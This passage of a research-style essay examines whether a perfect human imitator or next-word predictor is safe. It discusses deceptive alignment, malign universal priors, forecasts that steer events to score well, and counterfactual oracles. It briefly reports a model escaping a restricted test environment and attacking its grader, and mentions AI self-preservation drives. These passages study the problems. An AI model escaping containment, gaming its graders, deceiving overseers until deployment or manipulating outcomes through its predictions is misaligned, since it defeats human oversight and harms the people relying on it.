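Vasco Grilo, who had posted the paper, replied that most people don't want that much power. He argued that someone who receives ten million dollars will usually invest it sensibly rather than gamble it for a chance at ten trillion. Barnett accepted that people value extra wealth less as they get richer, and that an imitator would probably share this caution. He still thought that many people would take ten trillion dollars without anyone's consent if they could, and said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% would.

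The lack of data is a particular problem for a perfect predictor. No one has ever ruled the whole world, so the only first-person accounts of doing so are fiction. A prompt that puts the speaker in that position will either be outside the distribution, where the loss doesn't constrain the predictor's output, or look like the opening of a novel. The second premise is a reasonable judgement about human nature, but a record of what people have written can't confirm it.

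Geoffrey Miller raised a different objection in the same discussion: some people do want humanity to die out, or at least want most people dead. Grilo answered that such groups can't afford to train the leading models, and that calling for extinction is very different from being willing to cause it. The point about cost doesn't help much with a predictor of the whole web, because it models extremists too. If a prompt reads like the start of an extremist's manifesto, the predictor will put most of its weight on writers for whom the second premise is least reliable, and the protection then comes mainly from those writers' lack of ability.

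A single run of the predictor has roughly that limit, since it continues a conspirator's notes with the conspirator's own plan. Barnett's reason for optimism therefore applies quite well to a perfect predictor, but it no longer holds when someone runs a great many copies at once.

### Copies, speed and access

In the 2025 paper that proposed the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, reject the idea that imitating humans keeps a system's abilities at a human level. An imitator draws on nearly everything people have written, so it has broader knowledge than any individual. It can also use search programs and other tools, work much faster than a person, and share information among millions of running copies.

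A million copies working at fifty times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as 50 million people, the population of a large country. Countries have done enormous damage without ending humanity. But the people in a country disagree, sleep, gossip and inform on each other. Unlike any historical population, copies that share a prompt may all have the same aim.

Many copies of a person can together produce an abnormal result even if each copy behaves normally. For example, many investors sell their shares when the price falls by 5%. If a million copies of one such investor watch the same price, they may all sell within a second and cause a crash. The third premise assumes that a very unhuman result shows that the imitator is poor, but this crash could happen even if every copy imitated the investor perfectly.

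The problem doesn't arise when one imitator takes over one person's job. Write $h_t$ for everything that has happened before step $t$, $a_t$ for the worker's next action and $o_t$ for what the world does in response. With $\pi$ for the worker's habits and $\nu$ for the behaviour of the world, the probability of a whole history is

$$P(a_1,o_1,\ldots,a_m,o_m) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,\nu(o_t \mid h_t,a_t).$$

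If the imitator has the same $\pi$ as the person in every situation, the product is the same, and so is the probability of any event, including a disaster. A series of ordinary acts by the imitator therefore can't lead to any outcome more often than the person's own acts would have. This requires the imitator to see whatever the person would have seen, as the prize-box game showed. It also requires $\nu$ to stay the same, which it won't if copies have also replaced the worker's colleagues, customers and inspectors.

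Small errors matter more over a long job. An imitator that departs from the person's behaviour in one step out of a thousand has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand steps. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that one mistake can lead to completely different events. They propose an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the remaining probability to ask the human. For example, if it gives 60% to one action and 30% to another, it asks for help the other 10% of the time. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the human in charge throughout, there is an upper limit on how likely it can become with the imitator acting. The requests for help quickly become rare. This guarantee doesn't require perfect imitation, but it does require someone to be available to answer.

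### Training an imitator for reward

Many developers who use reinforcement learning to train a base model further add a penalty for moving too far from it, measured by the KL divergence. They hope the resulting assistant will avoid whatever the base model would almost never do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show why this can fail when the base model is an imperfect imitation of people we trust.

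Suppose the base model gives a 1% probability to an action that a trusted person never performs. The base model is still a nearly perfect model of the person, with a divergence of only 0.01 nats. A retrained model that also performs the action 1% of the time incurs no penalty, even though the person would never do it.

An imitator is bound to make errors of this kind in new situations, because it doesn't know enough to rule out actions it has never seen. Reward training can then find those actions and make them more likely. Cohen and colleagues prove that in an unprecedented situation with a simple description, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying fairly close to an idealised imitator. More human data helps only by leaving fewer simple situations that are unprecedented, and their number falls extraordinarily slowly. They also retrained a model, using the base version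 of Mixtral-8x7B as the imitator, and found that reward training exploited the imitator's failure to rule out simple behaviour. The result was bad but not catastrophic, and they consider today's systems too weak to show the full effect.

A perfect imitator of a trusted person would remove this loophole. It assigns zero probability to any action the person never takes, so a retrained model that might take such an action would incur an infinite divergence penalty. However, very few acts have zero probability in human writing as a whole. Raising an act's probability from one in a million to one half adds about 6.2 nats of divergence. Whether an assistant keeps the limits of its base model therefore depends on how much total divergence the developers allow and how strongly they reward the act.

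### Goal-directed parts inside a predictor

In the rest of their paper, Cohen and Hutter respond to six arguments that an imitator would cause extinction. One is Branwen's story about an AI that mistakes itself for a fictional villain, and another concerns hostile explanations of the data in a universal prior. In the other four, the danger comes from planning that develops inside the predictor.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a very good predictor has to choose what to think about, and that the part making these choices has the goal of predicting accurately. Control over the world would help with most goals, so this part might try to seize it. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part needs beliefs about what its actions do. During training, its actions have visibly affected only the computation behind its next prediction, so the simplest theory that fits the evidence is that they affect nothing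 else.

One could object that a good predictor knows a great deal about Earth, including the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter answer that this is knowledge of what actually happens. To plan, the part would need to know what would happen if it acted differently, and a theory that connects each possible action to the state of one machine on Earth is more complicated. This reply is plausible for training on recorded text, but it would be much weaker for a system that had also learned from using real tools, because that system would have seen its actions affect the outside world.

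David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that a good imitator of human decisions should recover the planning process behind them, so imitation seems especially likely to produce a mesa-optimizer. Cohen and Hutter worry that the imitator may learn "achieve this goal" instead of "achieve this goal as a human would", because the first rule is simpler, and then plan far better than any human.

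Cohen and Hutter argue that a learner clever enough to plan a task by first gaining control of the world should be able to tell such planning from the human kind, because no human has ever planned that way. Similarly, a model trained on a delivery driver's routes could use the short rule "take the fastest road", but that rule predicts the trips badly if the driver also stops for coffee and avoids a street where a dog once bit him. People may have happened to act optimally in a few contexts, but a rule that predicts optimal behavior there and human behavior elsewhere is a clumsy account of the whole dataset.

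In 2023, Yudkowsky argued that anything able to simulate a person reasoning about means and ends must itself contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter agree but deny that the predictor would use this ability for its own ends. A predictor that works out how someone would order computer parts has computed which emails that person would send, but it hasn't sent them. As with the live terminal, the emails would be sent if a developer connected the output to an email account, but the order would still be the one the imitated person would place.

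The last argument concerns deceptive alignment, the inner failure in which a part with its own goal predicts well only until deployment. Cohen and Hutter object that the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, which described this possibility, takes its examples from reinforcement learning, and they give two reasons why imitation differs:

- A part that exists only because it helps with the next prediction has no need to believe in a world that continues after the next training update, so it has little reason to plan for deployment.
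- Somewhere in the network, another part must compute what a human would do. The deceptive part only has to approve the result each time, which a constant "yes" could do equally well. Training will therefore tend to wear the deceptive part away or put its parameters to better use.

They admit that the second reason depends on how the network is built and isn't conclusive, particularly if the two parts share parameters.

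| Feared event | Kind of problem | Can it change a perfect predictor's output? |
|---|---|---|
| A part seeks control in order to predict better | Inner alignment, or a side channel | No |
| The imitator learns optimal planning instead of human planning | Inner alignment | No, on prompts within the distribution |
| A planning routine acts on its own behalf | Inner alignment | No |
| A part predicts well until deployment | Inner alignment | No |
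| The predictor continues a story about a hostile AI | Outer alignment | Yes, because the story is the correct prediction |

The four planning arguments are therefore very relevant to whether training would produce a faithful predictor. They hardly affect whether we should want one, except in the case of a system that predicts perfectly and also does damage through its hardware.

### Imitating a chosen person

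A developer who can choose whom a model imitates can pick better examples than the average writer on the web. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states the basic idea that an agent that imitates aligned human behaviour well enough should also be aligned. It also lists drawbacks: experts in the task have to supply the examples, the agent has to keep behaving well in new situations, and even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the people it imitates.

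Hubinger's case for imitative amplification tries to get past that last limit. Developers train a model $M$ to answer each question $q$ as a particular person would if that person could consult $M$. With the lowest possible loss,

$$M(q) = H(q, M),$$

where $H(q,M)$ stands for the person's answers, with their probabilities, when the person can put further questions to $M$. But $M$ is itself equivalent to the person consulting $M$, so the formula unfolds into a tree of people consulting people. Alignment researchers call this tree HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". Asked how a town should prevent floods, the person at the top might ask one copy about drains, another about building rules and a third about costs. If everyone asks three questions and the tree stops five levels below the top, 364 people contribute to the answer.

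Hubinger prefers this scheme mainly because we know what its optimum is. If developers instead reward the model for answers that the person approves of, the best model is whichever wins the most approval, and people are easy to flatter and mislead. We also don't know the best strategy in a debate between two AIs with a human judge. We can at least reason about what each member of a tree of 364 copies of one person would do, although nobody has seen such a tree.

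Imitating a chosen person also avoids several of the problems with imitating web text. The person is trying to help whoever asks, and their answer defines the correct prediction for any new question. They can also work from the same prompt as the model. If the prompt leaves out a patient's blood pressure, they would say they don't know it, and a perfect imitator would do the same.

These benefits depend on choosing a suitable person and giving good instructions. Hubinger and colleagues note that pure imitation has much the same safety benefits as predicting careful humans, but that there is no reason to expect it to be more capable than the people it imitates. A general predictor can at least describe people more capable than any it has seen, if a prompt implies that they exist.

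Hubinger answered several doubts about the tree by saying that it is "just a bunch of humans". A commenter replied that human society is too, and that it often does things no single intelligent person would decide on. A misleading argument or a threat could also corrupt one person, who would then pass it on to others. If each of the 364 people has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupted, there is a 31% chance that at least one of them will be. Because they are all copies of the same person, an argument that fools one of them may fool all of them.

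Developers could reduce this risk by showing each person only a very small piece of the problem. But a person who sees very little can do little except follow rules, and people each following a simple rule can together run any computer program, including one that none of them understands. Hubinger would instruct them not to do this. Critics doubted that the tree could still solve hard problems under such an instruction, and one pointed out that a tree allowed to answer only arithmetic questions would be trivially safe. Hubinger accepted the point and said he thought a carefully instructed tree was more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned.

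### Whether human text carries human values

Some writers think that imitating ordinary human text already provides much of what imitating a chosen person would. The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) argues that models absorb values from the text they learn to predict. To continue an argument, an apology or a promise, a model has to represent what people count as a good reason, a fault or a broken commitment. Later training only has to select from norms the model has already learned. On this view, we should expect a language model to be partly aligned before anyone tries to align it.

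A perfect predictor would know human norms, since it couldn't otherwise predict how people react when somebody breaks one. But it would know equally well how people break them. The essay accepts that models inherit "all of us", and that a base model produces unsafe text with very little steering. Its claim is about what the model writes when nobody is steering it. A perfect predictor's unsteered text would be, on average, as decent as the human text it was trained to predict.

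The essay cites as evidence a March 2026 study that compared how well base models and their retrained versions predicted people's decisions in strategic games. Base models were the better predictors by nearly ten to one when players met repeatedly, but retrained models did better in single rounds. The essay concludes that base models capture more fully how people treat each other over time. Because people retaliate as well as reciprocate, the result is better evidence that base models imitate people faithfully than that they would behave kindly.

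The essay also proposes a test. Its view would be wrong if the framing of a question did not affect how humanlike a base model's behaviour was. A perfect predictor of ordinary human text would easily pass this test, but so would a perfect predictor trained only on the letters of swindlers and torturers. Passing shows only that a model has learned the norms in its corpus, whether or not those norms are good.

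The best-known reply to such claims is that an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well isn't a saint because of it. Cosmos Institute raises this objection itself and answers that the actor has still absorbed the moral understanding that later training relies on. This is a good answer to the view that a base model is a blank slate, but it doesn't show that the predictor favors the saint's behavior over the villain's, and the loss doesn't train it to.

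Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), start from the same premise but reach a more worrying conclusion. They think training a system to imitate what people write plausibly leads it to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, and that later training on human approval makes this worse. Cohen is also a co-author of this paper, and its position is compatible with his argument about extinction, because a system with ordinary human drives could do great harm and still be a good imitation. The paper distinguishes honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that chooses its predictions for their effects. A perfect predictor does the first, but a program that samples from its predictions and carries them out can behave like the agent being predicted.

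The essay treats recent misconduct by AI systems as further evidence that they inherit traits from humans. Mythos, a model that Anthropic described in April 2026, broke out of a restricted environment during testing and, on another occasion, attacked a program grading its work. The essay compares this to a desperate professional taking shortcuts. The comparison may be right, but Mythos had a lot of training beyond prediction, so we can't tell from its behaviour how much came from human text. A human-like motive also wouldn't reduce the harm to someone whose computer such a system had broken into.

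If text does carry values in the essay's sense, a developer has less to teach, because a predictor that can already write as an honest adviser needs only a little further training to do so by default. The essay concedes that a little training in the other direction can also remove the good behaviour, as happened in the experiments with insecure code and bad medical advice.

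## Malign priors and self-fulfilling predictions

Two arguments against the objective would apply even if a developer deleted every false, cruel or fictional page from the corpus, so that nobody could object to anything the predictor imitated. The first concerns how a predictor chooses between explanations that fit its training text equally well, and the second concerns predictions that change what they predict.

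### Explanations with agents inside them

No finite amount of text determines what comes next, so a learner needs a starting preference among explanations. Solomonoff induction, which *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes as a theoretical ideal for predicting the output of computable processes, gets this preference from a universal prior. It gives every computer program of $\ell$ bits a starting weight proportional to $2^{-\ell}$, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. It then discards the programs that don't match the data and uses the weights of the rest to predict what comes next. No real machine can do this, because there are infinitely many programs to run.

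In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may be "malign". Mark Xu later filled in the argument with examples in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Some short programs describe whole universes with simple laws.
2. In some of those universes, intelligent life evolves and acquires enormous computing power.
3. Some of these beings want to influence other universes, and they work out that somebody elsewhere may be making important decisions with a universal prior.
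4. They produce a stream of data that matches what this person has observed, and keep it accurate until a false prediction would serve their purposes.
5. A program that runs their universe and prints the stream fits all the data so far. If it is short enough, it has much of the weight, and at the critical moment the predictor's forecast is the one they chose.

A predictor that gives 90% of its weight to a hypothesis containing these beings will mostly predict what they would write, even though they exist only inside the hypothesis and nothing travels between universes.

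### Whether the hostile explanation is short enough

The whole argument depends on the fifth step. In the paper that defends imitation, Cohen and Hutter object that the hostile explanation is needlessly complex, because it accounts for the same text as the ordinary explanation but adds an extra world and its inhabitants' plans.

The best reply is that a short program can produce an elaborate world. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* calls the predictor's world Predictoria and the hostile one Adversaria. An explanation of Predictoria's data has to specify the laws of physics, the starting conditions, and a pointer to where the data appear. The post quotes Wei Dai, who supposes that both worlds have the same laws. Adversaria's civilisation and computers then need no separate description, because they develop from its starting conditions. If Adversaria runs a trillion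 simulations of Predictoria, and pointing to one of them takes about as many bits as pointing to the original, the simulations together far outweigh the original.

The post's writer at first rejected the argument because Adversaria's program also has to specify which planet to simulate, but changed their mind after considering how many bits it takes to specify where the data come from. Under a universal prior, the data could have come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the ordinary explanation needs bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to a thinking being. Adversaria's inhabitants care only about beings who make decisions, so their program needs few bits to specify this. A person wouldn't need those bits either, since anyone who is reasoning already knows that a reasoner is doing the observing. Solomonoff induction lacks this knowledge because it doesn't represent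 itself as running on a computer inside the world.

The writer still guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. Adversaria has to be simple, yet produce intelligent life fairly early, because a pointer to a very late moment in its history would be long. Its inhabitants have to care a great deal about worlds they can never visit, and they may have to coordinate with rivals who have the same idea. Their hypothesis also loses weight over time, because every moment at which they would interfere that passes without interference counts against it. These moments become rare, since they must have short descriptions and there are only so many of those. These are good reasons to doubt that the prior is malign, but they don't prove that it isn't, and nobody has calculated the two program lengths.

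*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* argues that the problem doesn't depend on the universal prior. Any capable reasoner might conclude that it is probably in a simulation and start predicting what the simulators will do next. If it is actually in the real world, its predictions then depend on what its imagined simulators want.

### A fault in the objective or in the learner

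Hubinger based his 2020 doubt about microscope AI on Christiano's argument. He treated optimal prediction as Bayesian inference on the universal prior. If that prior is malign, the best possible predictor is malign too, and the flaw is in the objective.

He judged imitative amplification by a more generous standard. In a footnote, he treats its optimum as a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Because imitation is also prediction, *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* argues for using the same standard in both cases.

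Finnveden answers that there are many universal priors, one for each programming language, and that they disagree, so inference on an arbitrary one can't be perfect prediction. Even if nearly all of them are malign, the one that does best on everything the model ever encounters won't be, because the agents inside a malign prior must at some point give up accuracy to get what they want. This is the argument that an optimal model has no freedom, applied to priors. A predictor that follows such agents is not optimal, so Finnveden calls this an inner alignment problem. He compares it to the fear that training will produce a mesa-optimizer, since in both cases the learner's own bias favours something that predicts well until deployment and then pursues its own goals.

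Rohin Shah agreed with the classification and gave what he thought was a simpler reason: Solomonoff induction is a way of learning, whereas outer alignment at optimum concerns the lowest possible loss. The danger comes from how Solomonoff induction behaves after a finite amount of data. With infinite data, it isn't malign in the usual sense, whichever programming language defines its prior.

A standard inequality shows how far this reassurance goes. Suppose the true process $P$ has a program of $K$ bits. The predictor's mixture $M$ includes that program with a weight of at least $2^{-K}$, so for any text $x$,

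$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K}P(x), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad -\log M(x) \le -\log P(x) + K\log 2.$$

The predictor's total loss exceeds that of the true process by at most $K\log 2$ nats, however long the text. If $K$ were 1,000, the limit would be 693 nats, which is negligible when averaged over a trillion tokens. But if the hostile programs hold half the weight when they deviate, and the true program holds the other half and still predicts correctly, the deviation adds at most 0.69 nats to the loss. The limit therefore allows about a thousand such deviations and doesn't restrict when they occur.

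Two commenters on the Adversaria post disagreed about this. One proposed a version of Solomonoff induction with caps on program length and running time, and relied on its error bound. The other replied that an agent inside the prior could wait as long as it liked before making a false prediction. It could also make false predictions about options that nobody was likely to choose, since nobody would ever check those predictions.

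More data of the same kind wouldn't help either, because if the hostile program predicts ordinary web pages exactly as well as the true one, more ordinary pages won't change their relative weights. Only data from situations where the hostile program would deviate can distinguish the two. Finnveden accepts that in practice nobody can guarantee such data.

One reader of Finnveden's essay objected that he had assumed we are not in a simulation, and thought it unwise to build an AI on an assumption its builders think may be false. Finnveden replied that infinite data would reveal any simulators who intervene, because it would include their interventions. Simulators who never intervene make no difference to the predictions.

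### Whether prediction is a definite objective

Another commenter thought the classification went wrong earlier, because "prediction" isn't a well-defined optimisation problem. Even after someone chooses a loss, there is no expected loss to minimise until they also choose a prior. More specific problems are well defined, such as finding the most probable explanation under a given prior, or minimising squared error plus a fixed penalty for complexity. One can ask whether each combination of loss and prior is outer aligned, and the answer will partly depend on whether it discourages mesa-optimizers. On this view, an objective has to be inner aligned to count as outer aligned, so the two terms no longer describe separate problems.

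The commenter also considered Finnveden's terminology, in which the target is the loss on whatever the model will actually encounter. Prediction then looks outer aligned, at least in the sense of not being malign. But this gains almost nothing, because anyone who could predict that well could also predict which models would turn against their users and penalise them in training. The commenter concluded that "prediction is outer-aligned" is technically true, but that prediction is "the whole inner alignment problem".

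The malign prior objection holds for learning from a finite corpus. It is weaker against a perfect predictor, because all of that predictor's probabilities come from the process that produced the text, so there is no prior to choose. Malign agents could influence its predictions only if someone defined that process by conditioning a universal prior on the corpus, which is the definition Finnveden rejected. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that training will reach a perfect predictor, but not a reason to refuse one.

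### Predictions that make themselves true

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a company building a machine that will predict everything from the weather to elections. An intern points out that once everybody uses the machine, its answers will shape events. If it predicts that shares will rise, people will buy them and push the price up. Several answers might each come true if the machine gave them, so something has to determine which one it gives.

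Suppose a forecasting system reports the chance that a small bank will fail this month, and the bank's customers read the report. If it reports 50%, enough of them withdraw their savings to make failure 50% likely. If it reports 99%, nearly all of them do, and failure is 99% likely. Both reports are accurate. Their expected losses are

$$-0.5\log 0.5 - 0.5\log 0.5 \approx 0.69, \qquad -0.99\log 0.99 - 0.01\log 0.01 \approx 0.06.$$

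A system that picks the accurate report with the lowest loss reports a 99% chance that the bank will fail, and the bank then almost certainly fails. The system picks this report only because a confident forecast scores better than an uncertain one when both would prove accurate.

For text that already exists, the entropy part of the loss was beyond the model's reach, and training could lower only the divergence. Here the report affects the entropy too. Write $f(q)$ for the chance of the event after a report of $q$. The expected loss is

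$$L(q) = H(f(q)) + D(f(q)\,\|\,q),$$

and a system can lower the first term by making the world more predictable. Finnveden excepts this case from his argument, and notes that a world in which everybody is dead would be pretty predictable.

Suppose that a report of 1% would also be accurate, because it keeps the customers calm. Its loss is also 0.06, so minimising loss no longer determines whether the bank survives. Finnveden distinguishes this case from one in which a single report has the lowest loss. If there is only one such report, the objective fixes the model's behaviour, and we can ask whether we like that behaviour. If there are several, someone has to check all the combinations of optimal reports, because Hubinger's definition requires *every* optimal model to be aligned. The objective fails that requirement here because one of the combinations ruins the bank.

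The same problem affects the definition of a perfect predictor as one whose probabilities equal those of the process. When the process responds to the predictor, a reported probability $q$ is accurate only if $f(q)=q$, where $f(q)$ is the actual probability given that report. This equation can have several solutions or none. For example, if a minister resolves to resign when the forecast puts the chance of resignation below 50%, and to stay otherwise, every forecast is wrong. If $f$ is continuous, at least one accurate report exists, because $f(q)-q$ can't be negative at $q=0$ or positive at $q=1$, so it must be zero for some $q$ from 0 to 1.

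### When the best score goes to an inaccurate report

So far the system has chosen only among accurate reports, but under the usual loss it can often do better with an inaccurate one. Suppose a festival is more likely to sell out if people expect it to, so that reporting a probability of $q$ makes the actual probability $f(q) = 0.35 + 0.5q$. The only accurate report is 70%.

| Reported chance | Actual chance after the report | Expected loss |
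|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.54 |
| 99% | 84.5% | 0.72 |

A report of about 90% has the lowest loss, although it is ten points too high. Exaggerating costs some accuracy but makes the outcome more certain, and up to a point the gain is larger. At an accurate report, the slope of the loss is

$$L'(q) = f'(q)\,\log\frac{1-q}{q},$$

which is zero only if the report has no influence at that point or the event is exactly 50% likely.

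Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved in 2023 that when forecasts influence outcomes, the report with the best expected score usually isn't what the forecaster believes. For events with two possible outcomes, where the forecast has limited influence, they showed how to design a scoring rule whose best report is as close to accurate as desired. For three or more outcomes, they proved that no scoring rule can do this. A language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens, so changing the loss function alone is unlikely to solve the problem in general.

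Another remedy is to find the report by repeated retraining, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied in 2020 in work on what they called performative prediction. At each round, the developer fits the model to the latest outcomes as if the model had not influenced them. In the festival example, a report of 50% produces a 60% chance, which becomes the next report and produces 65%, then 67.5%, and so on toward the accurate 70%. They proved that retraining converges in this way if the loss has a suitable shape and the world's response to the model is weak enough. Retraining stops at an accurate report because it never rewards the model for influencing outcomes. Where several reports are accurate, as in the bank example, it may stop at any stable one, depending on a starting point that nobody chose for the customers' benefit.

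Rubi Hudson (2024) examined forecasters that advise on decisions. Suppose a mayor asks what will happen under each of two flood plans, then carries out one. Only the forecast for that plan gets scored, so a forecaster gains by steering the mayor towards the more predictable plan, even if that plan will predictably lead to a flood. Hudson proposed using two forecasters and giving each its own score minus the other's. If both know the same things and report honestly, the difference is zero whichever plan the mayor picks, so neither gains from steering. If one misdescribes a plan to make the mayor avoid it, the other can score higher by describing it correctly.

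### Text that already exists

Pretraining on a fixed corpus gives a model none of these incentives. The next word of a page written in 2015 is the same whatever the model predicts. The model's errors don't enter the context either. If it predicts "Sydney" where the page has "Canberra", the context for the following word still contains "Canberra", so the model can't make later words easier to predict by changing its earlier predictions.

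The incentives could return, depending on how the optimum is defined. The commenter who asked for a prior noted that if "optimal" means optimal after deployment, the best model takes self-fulfilling predictions into account even though its training never rewarded this. For example, someone might ask the model for next month's newspaper and act on the result. In the commenter's view, defining the target by a universal prior or by possible histories brings the problem back, because both are accurate enough to include the effects of the predictions. Only a human standard avoids it, because people could notice the loop and refuse to take part.

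A weaker kind of feedback can occur without any forecast, because later models train on pages that earlier ones helped to write. Suppose that 60% of human pages on some question repeat a myth, that assistants always give the most common answer, and that assistants write 24% of the pages in the next corpus. The myth's share rises to $0.76 \times 60\% + 24\%$, or about 70%. If the assistants had sampled from accurate probabilities instead, it would have stayed at 60%.

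This corpus is easier to predict, so the next model's loss on the question is 0.61 nats rather than 0.67. The earlier model did not benefit, because its training was over. An incentive to influence later text would arise only if something selected models for that influence. For example, a company might keep whichever series of models had the lowest loss on new web pages, which would favour the series that had done most to make the web uniform. Shah's warning about outer loops around training applies to this kind of selection.

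### Scoring one prediction at a time

Under Finnveden's word-by-word definition of optimal performance, a model gets no credit for making later questions easier. He grants that, in the short run during supervised training, a network that did so might last slightly longer, because easy questions produce weaker corrections. He thinks a robot trained by reinforcement learning, by contrast, would have a lasting incentive to control its future challenges.

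Hubinger calls a model myopic if it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what a certain person would say, rather than by the output's later consequences. In his example of a non-myopic model, one that optimized for its later scores in imitative amplification might give the person consulting it simpler and less useful answers, because these would make that person easier to predict.

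Scoring predictions separately doesn't solve the problem in the bank example, because a single report changes the event that determines its own score, even when there is no later question. To prevent this, the developer has to treat the outcome as fixed when adjusting the model, as in the retraining example. If the developer instead tries out whole reports and reinforces those that score well, training will favor the 99% report.

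Shah had the more general reservation that the safety of these setups came entirely from the myopia, and he thought the strategy wouldn't extend to much else. A system meant to do important scientific work presumably needs a lot of time to think, and its early thoughts are useful only for their effect on later ones. He also imagined a literally optimal image classifier that took over the world through the butterfly effects of its labels, though he granted that one that simply knew all the right labels might score higher.

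### Forecasts that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed the *counterfactual oracle*, a design meant to stop a system from improving its score by influencing events through its answers. A random draw occasionally hides the system's answer from everyone, and the developers score only these hidden answers against what happens. Answers that people read earn the same fixed reward regardless of their content.

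Suppose the draw hides one forecast in a hundred, and the bank has a 5% chance of failing if nobody sees a forecast. The best report is then 5%, because only hidden forecasts are scored. A report of 99% would be badly wrong when hidden, and frightening the customers when it is shown would not improve the score. This requires that the system have no way to tell in advance whether its forecast will be hidden.

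This protection slows learning, because only one answer in a hundred provides a score. It also means that the forecast describes a world in which nobody read it. If a published figure of 5% makes some customers nervous and raises the real chance to 8%, the oracle's forecast was correct only for the case in which it stayed hidden. The difference may hardly matter for a question such as "Which experiment will succeed?", but it could be large for questions about markets or elections, where people most want forecasts.

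Copies of the same model can defeat the design. Suppose 1,000 newspapers each run a copy with its own random draw. When a draw hides one copy's answer, the customers still read about 989 identical answers from the others, so the hidden answer is scored on an outcome that the same forecast has influenced. If all the copies report a 99% chance that the bank will fail, the bank fails and the hidden copy scores well.

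Whether this creates an incentive depends on whether the copies' answers are treated as fixed or as varying together. A copy that takes the other answers as fixed can only match the outcome they produce, so it has no reason to prefer a predictable one. A copy that assumes the others will report whatever it reports can choose between outcomes, as can a developer who compares whole models by their average score. The natural fix is to use a single random draw to decide whether to hide all the copies' answers. This would be feasible for a research tool in one laboratory, but not for a model whose text is already all over the web.
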